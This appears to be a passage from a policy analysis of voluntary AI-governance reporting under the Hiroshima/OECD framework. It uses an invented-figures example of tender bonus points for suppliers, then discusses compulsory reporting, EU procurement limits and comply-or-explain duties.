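Rewarding participation with points in public tenders can conflict with making reports informative. In an example with invented figures, a government buys AI from 100 suppliers, 40 large and 60 small. Half of each group are careful, meaning that they follow the practices a good report would describe. The government offers suppliers that take part a few bonus points in its tenders, worth $100,000 a year to a large supplier and $10,000 to a small one.

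**Points for any report.** Completing the form costs $3,000, so all 100 suppliers report. This would meet a ministry's goal of raising participation, but a buyer learns nothing from the fact that a supplier has reported, because half of the reporters are careful, the same share as in the whole market. The points don't help anyone win either, since every supplier has them. Together, the suppliers have spent $300,000 to avoid falling behind each other.

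**Points for minimum content.** Now a report must name the person who can stop a release, describe the tests on the product for sale and link to the results. This costs a careful supplier $8,000, because it already has the material. All careful suppliers, large and small, join. A careless supplier has nothing to describe, so it either stays out or makes something up. If half the careless suppliers do the latter, 75 suppliers report and 50 of them are careful. The other 25 suppliers, which don't report, are all careless, so a missing report is now a useful warning. The buyer can also put the report's specific statements into the contract.

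**Points for an audited report.** An auditor charges $40,000, which brings the cost of reporting to $48,000. The 20 large careful suppliers find this worth paying, but no small supplier does. If the auditor catches nine false reports in ten, careless suppliers stay out too. The buyer can trust the 20 reports it gets but can infer much less from a missing report than before, because the cost also keeps out 30 careful small firms.

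| What earns the points | Suppliers that report | Careful among reporters | Careful among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any report | 100 | 50 (50%) | Nobody is left |
| A report with minimum content | 75 | 50 (67%) | 0 of 25 |
| An audited report | 20 | 20 (100%) | 30 of 80 (38%) |

A buyer who assumed that reporters were careful and all other suppliers were careless would be right about 50 suppliers under the first version, 75 under the second and 70 under the third. The minimum-content rule works better than the audit here, but only because half the careless suppliers are unwilling to invent answers and so stay out. If more than 60% of them were willing to, the buyer would be right about more suppliers under the audit.

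The example so far assumes that suppliers don't change their practices. If a careless large supplier could adopt the missing practices for $40,000 a year, it would gain by doing so and buying the audit, since the total cost of $88,000 is less than the points are worth. In time, all 40 large suppliers might report under the audit rule, and all of them would be careful. Under the minimum-content rule, it would be cheaper for the dishonest ones to keep lying. For small suppliers, the points are worth too little to cover the cost of new practices under either rule.

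This suggests requiring audits for large contracts, and minimum report content with occasional spot checks for small ones. Spot checks need a large penalty to deter false answers. A small supplier that invents its answers gains $2,000 a year after paying for the report, so if the buyer checks one report in ten, being caught must cost the supplier at least $20,000. For a large supplier, it must cost at least $920,000. A buyer may well be able to impose a loss of that size by cancelling a contract, but the OECD cannot do so by removing a company from a web page.

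Japan could easily add points for reports to its purchasing checklist, which already has optional bonus items. EU law, however, requires the criteria for awarding a contract to relate to what the buyer is purchasing, and excludes criteria about a bidder's general corporate policy. A European ministry might therefore not be allowed to give points for a company-wide report, but could probably ask about the tests on the product it is buying. Suppliers from countries outside the scheme would also be at a disadvantage, because they could not earn the points. Any government that rewards reports should either accept equivalent evidence from those suppliers or press the OECD to let them in.

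### The case for making reporting compulsory

Under all of these proposals, companies could still stay silent, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to do so. A legal duty to report would address this directly. It would also let readers compare companies across a whole industry instead of only the volunteers, as the US register of toxic emissions let researchers compare members of a voluntary scheme with non-members.

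In a June 2025 statement to G7 leaders, CAIDP welcomed the first Hiroshima reports but argued that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It urged governments to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. This goes further than requiring companies to fill in the questionnaire, because such a law could also require them to change what they do.

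Supporters of voluntary reporting reply that companies already face too many different rules. Salesforce argues that this hurts small firms most, because large ones can afford compliance staff. A duty to report in each G7 country, with its own form and deadline, could easily add to the problem. Ségerie and Salter, writing for the OECD, see the framework as a complement to EU regulation, not a replacement. It covers companies and countries that the EU rules do not reach, and it produces public documents, while much of the evidence under the EU rules goes only to the regulator.

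A more practical objection to making the present questionnaire compulsory is that, like giving points for any report, it would produce full participation but very little information. Companies that did not want to report would give the shortest answers their lawyers could defend. The eligibility rules are also so broad that a huge number of organisations might have to file, and no authority could check so many reports. A duty to report would therefore do little good without a much narrower set of questions and someone to verify the answers.

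The argument for requiring companies to report is much stronger for the few that build the most powerful models. The public bears some of the risk of those models without choosing to buy them, so it can't rely on customers to demand information. These companies are also few enough for a regulator to examine each one properly. The EU and California already require some of them to document or publish how they manage severe risks, and these laws apply to Meta and xAI, which have never filed a Hiroshima report.

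Governments could also impose a lighter duty, requiring large AI developers either to file a Hiroshima report or to publish their reason for not filing one. Companies listed in Britain have long had a similar duty to follow a corporate governance code or explain publicly why they don't. A company that chose not to file would only have to write a paragraph, and readers could no longer assume it hadn't heard of the scheme. Some companies would publish a bland excuse. But IBM, for example, might explain that it already publishes the same information elsewhere, which would be more useful to customers than its absence from the OECD's list.
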